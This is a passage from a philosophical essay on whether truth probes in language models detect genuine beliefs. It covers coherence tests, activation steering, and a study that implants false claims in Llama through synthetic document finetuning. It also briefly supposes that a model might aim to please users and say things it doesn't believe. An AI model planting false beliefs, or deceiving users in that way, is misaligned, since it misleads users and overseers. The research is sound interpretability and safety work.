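| Logistic regression, with labels | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mean difference, with labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| CCS, no labels | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Model's own output | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The supported answers are also the true ones, so they would score higher even without a premise if the model already encoded them as true. Comparing the same answer after an affirmed and a denied premise is therefore a better test. With logistic regression, calling the premise incorrect lowered the output for the supported answer by 19 points and raised it for the contradicted answer by 17. With CCS, the outputs moved in the same directions, but by only 6 points each.

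This result shows coherence that training did not impose. The CCS loss only concerns pairs in which the same answer is called correct and then incorrect, and the training texts contained no premises.

But the probes also respond to irrelevant text, which gives no reason to change a belief. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with an unrelated one and compared its effect with that of the original. A score of 0 would mean that the unrelated premise had no effect, and 1 that it had as much effect as the original. The scores were 0.90 for logistic regression, 0.79 for the mean-difference probe and 1.08 for CCS. When every word of the premise was replaced with random letters, the scores were 1.04, 0.68 and 0.95, respectively.

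These scores ignore the direction of the change. An irrelevant premise might push some answers up and others down, and those changes would largely cancel out in an average, while the effects of proper premises add up. So the table can show a clear average effect, and the model does seem to use the premise, but a researcher couldn't easily tell that use from noise on a single question.

Premises were also a new kind of input for these probes. When Schouten and colleagues included affirmed premises in the training texts, the scores for irrelevant text fell to between roughly 0.4 and 0.7. This is unsurprising for the labelled probes, because training on labels rewards using whatever helps to predict the answer. But the improvement also appeared with contrast-consistent reflection, a label-free variant of CCS that requires the two activations in a pair to be mirror images. Its average output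 for supported answers was 0.86 after an affirmed premise and 0.54 after a denied one. For contradicted answers the averages were 0.18 and 0.46. Its loss has no term for the relation between a premise and an answer. But it may have found a direction for whether an answer fits the text before it, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is true.

The most awkward results come from SNLI, where the sentences describe pictures that the model hasn't seen. For example, one premise is "Four children are playing in some water", and the claim to be judged is that the children are wet. Among probes trained without premises, logistic regression gave supported claims an average of 0.67 when the text called the premise correct and 0.75 when it called the premise incorrect. The mean-difference probe showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with 0.61 and 0.65. Denying a description shouldn't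 support the claim more than affirming it does, though some support is reasonable because the description might be wrong only about the number of children. These probes may have responded partly to the subject that the premise and claim share, regardless of whether the text affirmed or denied the premise.

Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models had only "a limited degree of coherence" and that nobody should attribute beliefs to them on the basis of current probes. They accept that the probes could be at fault, but think that using several methods makes this less likely. That helps, though all their probes use a single direction at the same token, so they could all miss the same thing.

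### Moving a premise along the direction

Schouten and colleagues also changed the model's representation of the premise without changing the text. While Llama-2-13b processed an affirmed premise, they shifted its activations towards the false end of the truth direction in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. The model then processed the answer as usual, and the probe measured the answer's position along the same direction.

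Outputs for supported answers fell by up to about ten percentage points, and outputs for contradicted answers rose. Shifts along the logistic regression direction had less effect than shifts along the other two directions tested, those from the mean-difference probe and contrast-consistent reflection.

The two kinds of answer moved in opposite directions, which matters more than how far they moved. If the model had only copied some of the premise's shift into the answer, both kinds would have moved towards the false end. The contradicted answers moved towards the true end, so the model must have used the shifted premise in a way that depended on how the answer was related to it. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that one truth-related state influences another as an inference would.

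This test is less independent than the one with probes trained on answers alone, because the team found the directions using texts that contained premises. The effect is also modest, at most ten points. A useful further check would be to shift an unrelated premise by the same amount. If that moved the answers as much as unrelated text did, the case for an inference would be weaker.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements together, using probes on whole activations and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and training probes on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Shifting activations along probe directions also reliably changed what models did afterwards. Coherence was only "moderate", so a direction can reliably affect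 a model's behaviour even when the verdicts along it are less coherent.

### Made-up towns

A rational person who believes that Surat is in India shouldn't give up that belief on learning about some unrelated town. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) based their test in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* on a similar idea, the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory that rational beliefs remain stable under small, justified changes in the evidence.

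The study used statements that are neither true nor false. Some were about invented things absent from the training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Others came from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. It first trained a probe on labelled statements to separate true ones from everything else. It then retrained the probe with the invented statements counted as true, and checked which ordinary truths the probe no longer accepted.

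Over 16 models, the new probe dropped 2.1% of all the true statements tested about cities, 4.5% of those about medicines and 32.7% of those about the meanings of words. Of the true statements that the first probe had accepted, it dropped about 2%, 6% and 47%, respectively. Counting the fictional statements as true led to smaller losses, at most 4.1% of all the statements tested. For cities, the loss from invented towns was hardly greater than the 1.8% lost from counting random activations as true.

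Dies and colleagues call these changes retractions of belief, but only the probe changed, and the models' activations were identical before and after. The results show that the activations for invented definitions lie close to those for real ones, so a probe boundary that includes the invented definitions tends to cut through the real ones. That is a reason to distrust small differences in a probe's output, but it isn't evidence that a model revised any belief.

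Their other experiment did change what the models computed. They put 100 of the invented statements in the prompt and then asked the models whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The models had originally accepted 61% of the true statements about cities, and adding the invented statements made them stop accepting 59% of those. Fictional statements had a smaller but still large effect.

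This looks like a serious failure of coherence, since claims about Norminsk have no bearing on Surat. But 100 lines about nonexistent towns might also suggest that the question isn't about the real world, or make the answer "neither" more likely. Adding 100 ordinary true statements instead would help separate these explanations.

### Do implanted beliefs spread?

If a model's beliefs depend on each other, changing one should change others. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

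- **Prompting** put a persuasive text with the claim in the model's instructions.
- **Mechanistic editing** altered particular weights associated with the claim.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as if the claim were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They then gave the model tasks that didn't mention the claim. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for heat in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one.

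Claims implanted through prompts or documents influenced the model on all three kinds of task, though the most absurd claims had less effect. In one case, a false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, often changing one aspect of the claim without changing what followed from it.

Some of this coherence may have come from the documents. Slocum and colleagues generated them from a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including supporting reasons and possible implications. If some documents discussed the effect of hotter ovens on bakeries, the model could have learned the consequence along with the claim. This probably doesn't explain all of the coherence, because writing code for an oven is very different from continuing a textbook page. A cleaner test would remove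 every document that mentions the consequence being tested.

The spread was also incomplete. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Saying that the new claim had spread only to some uses is simpler than saying, as Davidson might have, that the two answers came from separate parts of a divided mind.

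Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. It classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false for most claims, but not for the most absurd ones. Because the probe's training hadn't included these claims, the reversal of both answers is another case of coherence that the training didn't impose.

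But the probe gave much the same result for claims that appeared only in the prompt. The prompted models often gave up these claims when another model argued against them, while models trained on documents mostly kept theirs. So the probe couldn't distinguish a claim the model had adopted for one conversation from one it would defend. The probe's results for a statement and its alternative can be coherent without showing how firmly the model holds either.

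A harder test gave a different result. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then looked for a direction that would separate all false statements from all true ones, including claims they hadn't used to find it. This direction identified most of the implanted false claims but missed the most plausible ones implanted with documents, such as claims about events after the model's original training data ended. They point out that a difference doesn't prove the model disbelieves a claim, because the generated documents may leave other traces. For example, the documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages.

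### Coherence, influence and content

Most of these results concern whether a probe's outputs are coherent. A probe that generalizes from statements to their negations, or to conjunctions, gives consistent outputs on separate texts, but one output need not influence another. Two good thermometers in the same room will show the same temperature even though neither affects the other. The tests on negation and conjunction are therefore compatible with a model whose beliefs about different matters are entirely separate.

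The premise experiments and the implanted claims go further, because the researchers changed one thing and observed a change in another. The premise shift is the clearest case because the text stayed the same and the two kinds of answer moved in opposite directions. The spread of implanted claims covers many more subjects and several steps of reasoning, but the training documents make it harder to interpret. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that some truth-related states in these models depend on others for their *strength*, meaning how firmly the model treats a claim as true.

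None of the results shows whether a belief's content depends on other beliefs. For example, one model came to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for cakes and changed its maintenance budget to match. An atomist can say that the model's beliefs about ovens and budgets kept their contents, and that it only drew new conclusions from a new premise. A holist can say that the change slightly altered what the model means by "baking". Both would expect the same code, budget and probe outputs.

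The failed edits don't decide between holism and atomism either. When an edit changes one sentence and none of its consequences, a holist will say that the model has acquired a stored reply instead of a belief about cakes. An atomist can say that it has acquired the belief but doesn't use it. To choose between these descriptions, a researcher would need a way to tell what a state is about without relying on its connections to other states, and none of these experiments provides one.

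## Can someone who rejects interpretivism use these probes?

Yes, and many philosophers of mind would have to use them without accepting interpretivism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that "probably the majority" of them hold some form of representationalism about belief. A representationalist can use the consistency constraint only to search for beliefs, as a coin hunter can use a metal detector without thinking that being metal makes something money. But metal detectors also react to bottle tops, so the coin hunter has to inspect what she digs up. A representationalist likewise needs some account of what makes a consistent direction a belief.

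### What makes a state belief-like

Herrmann and Levinstein answer with four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The accuracy requirement applies only to questions the model should be able to answer, such as whether Paris is in France, and not to whether people have free will. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, since whoever controls the training data could trick a model into terrible beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to check, and because true beliefs explain a model's success in a way that merely reasonable ones don't.

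Coherence covers rewordings and logical combinations of sentences as well as negation. Uniformity requires the model to encode truth the same way across subjects. Suppose true sentences lay at one end of a line when they were about cities and at the other end when they were about numbers. A researcher who knew about the switch could still tell true sentences from false ones on both subjects, but the representation would not be uniform.

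Use means that the model tends to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. In one of their examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. A researcher then shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. Most cases are harder to test, because the effect of a belief depends on what else is going on in the model. For example, a liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, but says different things.

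Coherence is the requirement that seems to bring in the interpretivist's holism, and Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for it. First, measurements should be consistent, whether they are of length or belief. Second, in decision theory, formal epistemology and radical interpretation, credences are usually defined over whole families of related propositions and are supposed to obey the laws of probability. If belief is to help explain why models succeed, they argue, it should at least approximate rational credence. Third, they want to be able to see the model as viewing the world in roughly one way. If a probe gave very different outputs for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", they wouldn't know what the model really believed.

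An atomist can accept the reasons from measurement and success. Contradictory beliefs are a poor guide to action, however each belief gets its content. The demand for a single view of the world is harder for her to accept. She could reply that the model has two conflicting beliefs, and that there is nothing further to find out about which one it really holds.

### The footnote

In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein say that Davidson and Lewis treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs. They say their own coherence requirement "serves a similar role". They write that without some coherence across rewordings and logical combinations, we can't make sense of a model as representing truth instead of showing superficial patterns.

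This sounds like constitutive rationality, but it commits them to less than Davidson's view does. The coherence they mention holds among a statement, its paraphrases and its compounds. The footnote doesn't imply that a belief about Paris gets its content from beliefs about rivers or governments, so a molecularist could accept all of it. The footnote only adds a minimum to the main text's claim that more coherence makes a state more belief-like, other things being equal. A rather incoherent state above that minimum could still be somewhat belief-like if it did well on the other requirements.

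The requirements are therefore best understood as a graded test that nearly any theory of belief could adopt. Uniformity is the most distinctively representationalist of them. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that it goes against the spirit of theories that don't require internal representations, but they defend it on pragmatic grounds, since people couldn't do much with a representation whose format changed from topic to topic.

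*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly adopts the graded approach. Its experiments found little exact coherence in models' representations, but it argues that researchers can still use a formal theory as a reference and measure departures from it. An atomist and an interpretivist could use the same measurements and disagree only about how large a departure would rule out belief.

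### Activations as evidence for an interpretivist

Someone who reads activations can still be an interpretivist. Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of interpretation by the facts they start from. Behavioural interpretation, which he attributes to Davidson, starts from what a subject does. Physical interpretation, which he attributes to Lewis, starts from all the physical facts. Computational interpretation starts from a system's algorithm and states, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, these include the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

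Lewis (1974) allows the interpreter to know the mass and charge of every particle in Karl, his physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Chalmers remarks that nobody could interpret a person this way, but that it is more realistic for an AI system, because researchers can record its computational state almost completely.

A Lewisian would treat a probe's output as one more fact to fit into the overall interpretation. Suppose a probe indicates that a model believes a bridge is safe, but the model always plans long detours to avoid it. If nothing else explained the detours, the best interpretation of the model might be that it believes the bridge is unsafe and that the probe measures something else. A representationalist who cares about use would probably agree, but would treat the detours as evidence about the role of a particular state, whereas the Lewisian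 thinks they help determine what the model believes.

### Information and use

Chalmers also distinguishes two principles for deciding what a state represents. According to information principles, a state represents what it reliably correlates with, so a visual cell that fires when an edge is present represents an edge. According to use principles, a state represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. Chalmers thinks probing relies mainly on information, although researchers can add evidence of use by changing the state and watching the output. Model editing relies mainly on use. After one well-known edit, a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't lead the model to name the Eiffel Tower, so the new representation was fragile.

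CCS doesn't fit neatly under either principle. Its loss compares the probe's two outputs with each other, not with the world or with anything the model does later. Researchers check for information when they score the probe against labelled answers, and for use when they shift activations along the probe's direction. Someone can therefore run the search first and then apply her own theory of content to the result.

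Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. If flies usually cause a state in a frog's brain but bees sometimes do too, a simple causal theory implies that the state means "fly or bee", and then the frog never makes a mistake. The usual remedy is to say that the state's function is to detect flies, because evolution or training selected it for that, so it is wrong when a bee causes it.

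They describe a test for such errors, using grammar as the example. When a model wrongly writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the researcher checks whether a probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, she corrects that part of the activation and sees whether the verb becomes singular. The same procedure would work for truth. She could take a falsehood the model endorses, check that the probe classifies it as true, move the activation to the false end, and see whether the model stops endorsing it.

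This is probably the representationalist's best case. The test connects one state to one claim and to how the model uses that state, and it doesn't depend on whether the state agrees with other states. But it needs an independent theory of the state's function, and much of the philosophical disagreement would reappear over that theory.

### Two routes to belief

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) follow both routes. On the interpretationist (or interpretivist) route, a model's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Beliefs and desires must therefore be attributed together, and a truth probe could supply evidence only for the beliefs. On the representationalist route, they look instead for an internal state with the right content and causal role.

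They think instability is the most serious threat to interpretationist belief, since a small change to a prompt can change what a model does. One possible reply is that each conversation with a model creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess in one needn't share the goals of the agent writing poetry in another. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Coding agents strengthen the case for belief because they make plans and carry them out over many steps. But their users set their goals, and they typically start each session with no memory of the last.

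Instability is also a problem for representationalists, because a state that guides behaviour under only a few prompts may not play the role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein still conclude that the representationalist has the easier task, since researchers have complete access to a model's internal states and much less evidence from its behaviour. But a Lewisian has the same access, so the representationalist has an advantage only over interpretivists who count behaviour alone.

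Even those interpretivists now have more evidence to use. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single number, interpreted as a credence, can predict a model's answers to differently worded questions about the same case. In one task, the model saw a patient's medical details and had to either give the probability of chronic kidney disease or make a decision about testing. The decision prompts described the same trade-off in several ways, such as telling the model to act if the probability exceeded one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet at two to one.

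Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for each of 500 cases and added two further tasks, one about a game of hidden identities and one about predicting social science experiments. They estimated the number for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. Less capable models did much worse. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

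This weakens the objection from instability, at least for strong models on these tasks. It also shows that an interpretivist's own test may involve few connections between beliefs. The 16 answers all concern one question about one patient, so a model could pass even if its beliefs about kidneys were unconnected to its beliefs about diet. A useful next step would be to check whether a truth probe's output matches the number estimated from behaviour. If it did, both interpretivists and those who reject interpretivism would have reason to take the probe seriously.

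### Belief, acceptance and fragments

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a probe could satisfy all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements without detecting belief. It might detect acceptance instead. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan the whole trial on that basis while privately doubting it. What she accepts guides her behaviour, has to be fairly consistent, and may concern any topic.

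Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how each responds when circumstances change. Belief should respond to evidence and otherwise stay the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. The lawyer might stop treating her client as innocent if he asked to look after her children, even though she had learned nothing new about the case. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that even designing a suitable dataset would be a research project.

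They raise a similar problem about fragmented belief. If a subject has different beliefs in different contexts, as in Davidson's picture of a divided mind, a probe reading from one context shows at most the beliefs in one fragment. They conclude that researchers need to observe behaviour across many kinds of conversation.

The experiments on implanted facts support them, because the probe there couldn't distinguish a claim adopted for one conversation from one the model would defend. Slocum and colleagues also found that the original Llama model rated many of the generated documents as highly likely to be machine-written, and yet training on them changed what it treated as true. A believer who responds to evidence shouldn't be persuaded by articles she recognises as fabricated. (Training changes the weights directly, though, so it may be more like brain surgery than persuasion.)

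But the objection works better against a single probe score than against probing in general. Researchers can put the same claim into many contexts and read the activations in each. For example, they could have a model rely on a weather forecast to plan a picnic and then a rocket launch, and separately vary how good the forecast's record is. If the probe's output for "It will be dry tomorrow" dropped when only the stakes rose, it would look more like acceptance. They would still need behaviour to show that the model acts on the state, but that is already part of the requirement of use. Friedman and Duede don't dismiss work on internal mechanisms either, though they deny that it gives the whole account, or even the largest part of it.

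### Do the norms apply?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) question whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. They distinguish the irrational, such as a person whose contradictory beliefs violate a norm that applies to her, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which no such norm applies.

Their argument starts from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. If someone who isn't a head chef believes she is one, she has made a mistake, but she hasn't if she only imagines it. The states of a model that has only learned to predict text are supposed to help predict text instead. If a false but simple picture of the world helped more than a true one, using it would not be a mistake. On this argument, none of these states would be a belief, even if they represent the world.

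We also shouldn't expect such a model to be consistent, because text from the internet contradicts itself and a model that learned it well could do the same. People have a reason to be coherent because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, a model's internal states can acquire truth as a goal. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters really reward what they *believe* to be true, and leave the exact conditions open. But once a state aims at truth, contradictions get in its way. For credences, they use an argument that James Joyce published in 1998. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. We can measure its inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances from the truth, which is 1 for whatever happens and 0 for the alternative:

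| Credences in rain and no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the weather is. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible case. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models trained only to predict text are generally arational, but that the norms of coherence do apply to models tuned for truthfulness.

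However, they define credence without requiring coherence. To find a model's credence in a claim, they ask it whether the claim is true and compare the probabilities that it agrees and disagrees. If the model would agree with probability 0.6, disagree with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoid the question, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The definition allows its credence in the negation to be 0.75 too. That would make the model less rational, but these would still be its credences. On this view, the consistency term in CCS expresses a norm that credences should meet.

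In 2022, CCS succeeded with a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, that model probably had no beliefs, so CCS can succeed on a model without them. A critic could reply that their account gives too much weight to a state's history, since the same state might work the same way before and after further training. Either way, a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that it has found a belief.

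When a tuned model contradicts itself, it is also hard to tell whether it is being irrational or has accurately learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control. They report that in related work of this kind, a model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent its training data was. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect, but the same result could occur if the model simply reproduces whatever coherence its text contains.

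### A truth tag with no web

An atomist can build on that explanation. Perhaps a model tags each statement as true or false separately, and a statement and its negation get opposite tags because the training text is mostly consistent about negation. A probe could then find a consistent truth direction even if the model had no web of beliefs.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tag like this could arise. Very small models were trained on sequences of two facts, each with a subject and an attribute, such as France's capital and Paris, then Churchill's nationality and British. In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that detects an error in the first fact can therefore predict the second better by not relying on the attribute it has memorised. If 80% of the sequences are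 correct, detecting which kind of sequence it is provides up to about 0.72 bits of information per sequence. The models first memorised the facts and only later developed a direction that separated true sequences from false ones.

In the simplest version, the model compares the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. If they match, parts of the activation vector cancel out, which makes the vector shorter. The model then rescales every activation to the same length, which amplifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. The facts are arbitrary pairs, so knowing one gives no reason to believe another. A truth direction can therefore evidently exist even when the facts are not logically related.

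Real text has some of the structure that this requires. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of the mentioned events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as they would be if the false events were scattered at random.

But the small models' training data contained no negations. The atomist also has to claim that a larger model learns to reverse the comparison when a sentence contains "not". That seems plausible, because a passage that states that Paris is in France seldom goes on to deny it, but the experiment doesn't show that larger models learn this.

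An interpretivist would reply that a tag like this measures agreement with memory, not belief. A clerk could stamp documents "matches our records" without being able to read their language, and she wouldn't thereby believe what they say. To believe that Paris is the capital of France, a model would have to use the claim, for example to infer where the French president probably works. The interpretivist could add that if the tag handles "not" and "and" correctly and guides the model's plans, it is already part of the kind of pattern Davidson had in mind. The atomist can accept that the tag is part of such a pattern and still deny that its content depends on the pattern.

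Ravfogel and colleagues' tags are not completely isolated either, because a false statement lowers the model's confidence about the next one. But rational support depends on what the statements say, and this effect occurs whatever they are about, much as one obvious mistake makes a reader distrust the rest of an article.

This could also explain a result from Schouten and colleagues. When they shifted a premise towards the false end of the truth direction, supported answers looked less true and contradicted ones less false. The supported answers were also the true ones, so the same result should appear if a false-looking premise simply makes a model rely less on its memory, even if the model infers nothing from the premise.

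Researchers could separate the two explanations by using a false premise that supports a false answer, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which supports "Australia's parliament meets in Sydney". They would then shift the premise towards the *true* end. If the model has only separate tags and a general estimate of how reliable the text is, it should rely more on its memory, and the output for the claim about parliament should fall. If the model draws the inference, that output should rise. Shifting an unrelated false premise by the same amount would show how much of the change comes from reliability alone.

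If the output rose and the rise depended on the right premise, that would count strongly against the reading that nothing lies behind the tag, though it wouldn't refute atomism about content. If the output fell instead, the two sides could still disagree about whether the model has a belief about Australia's capital that it doesn't use or has no such belief, as they can when an edit fails.
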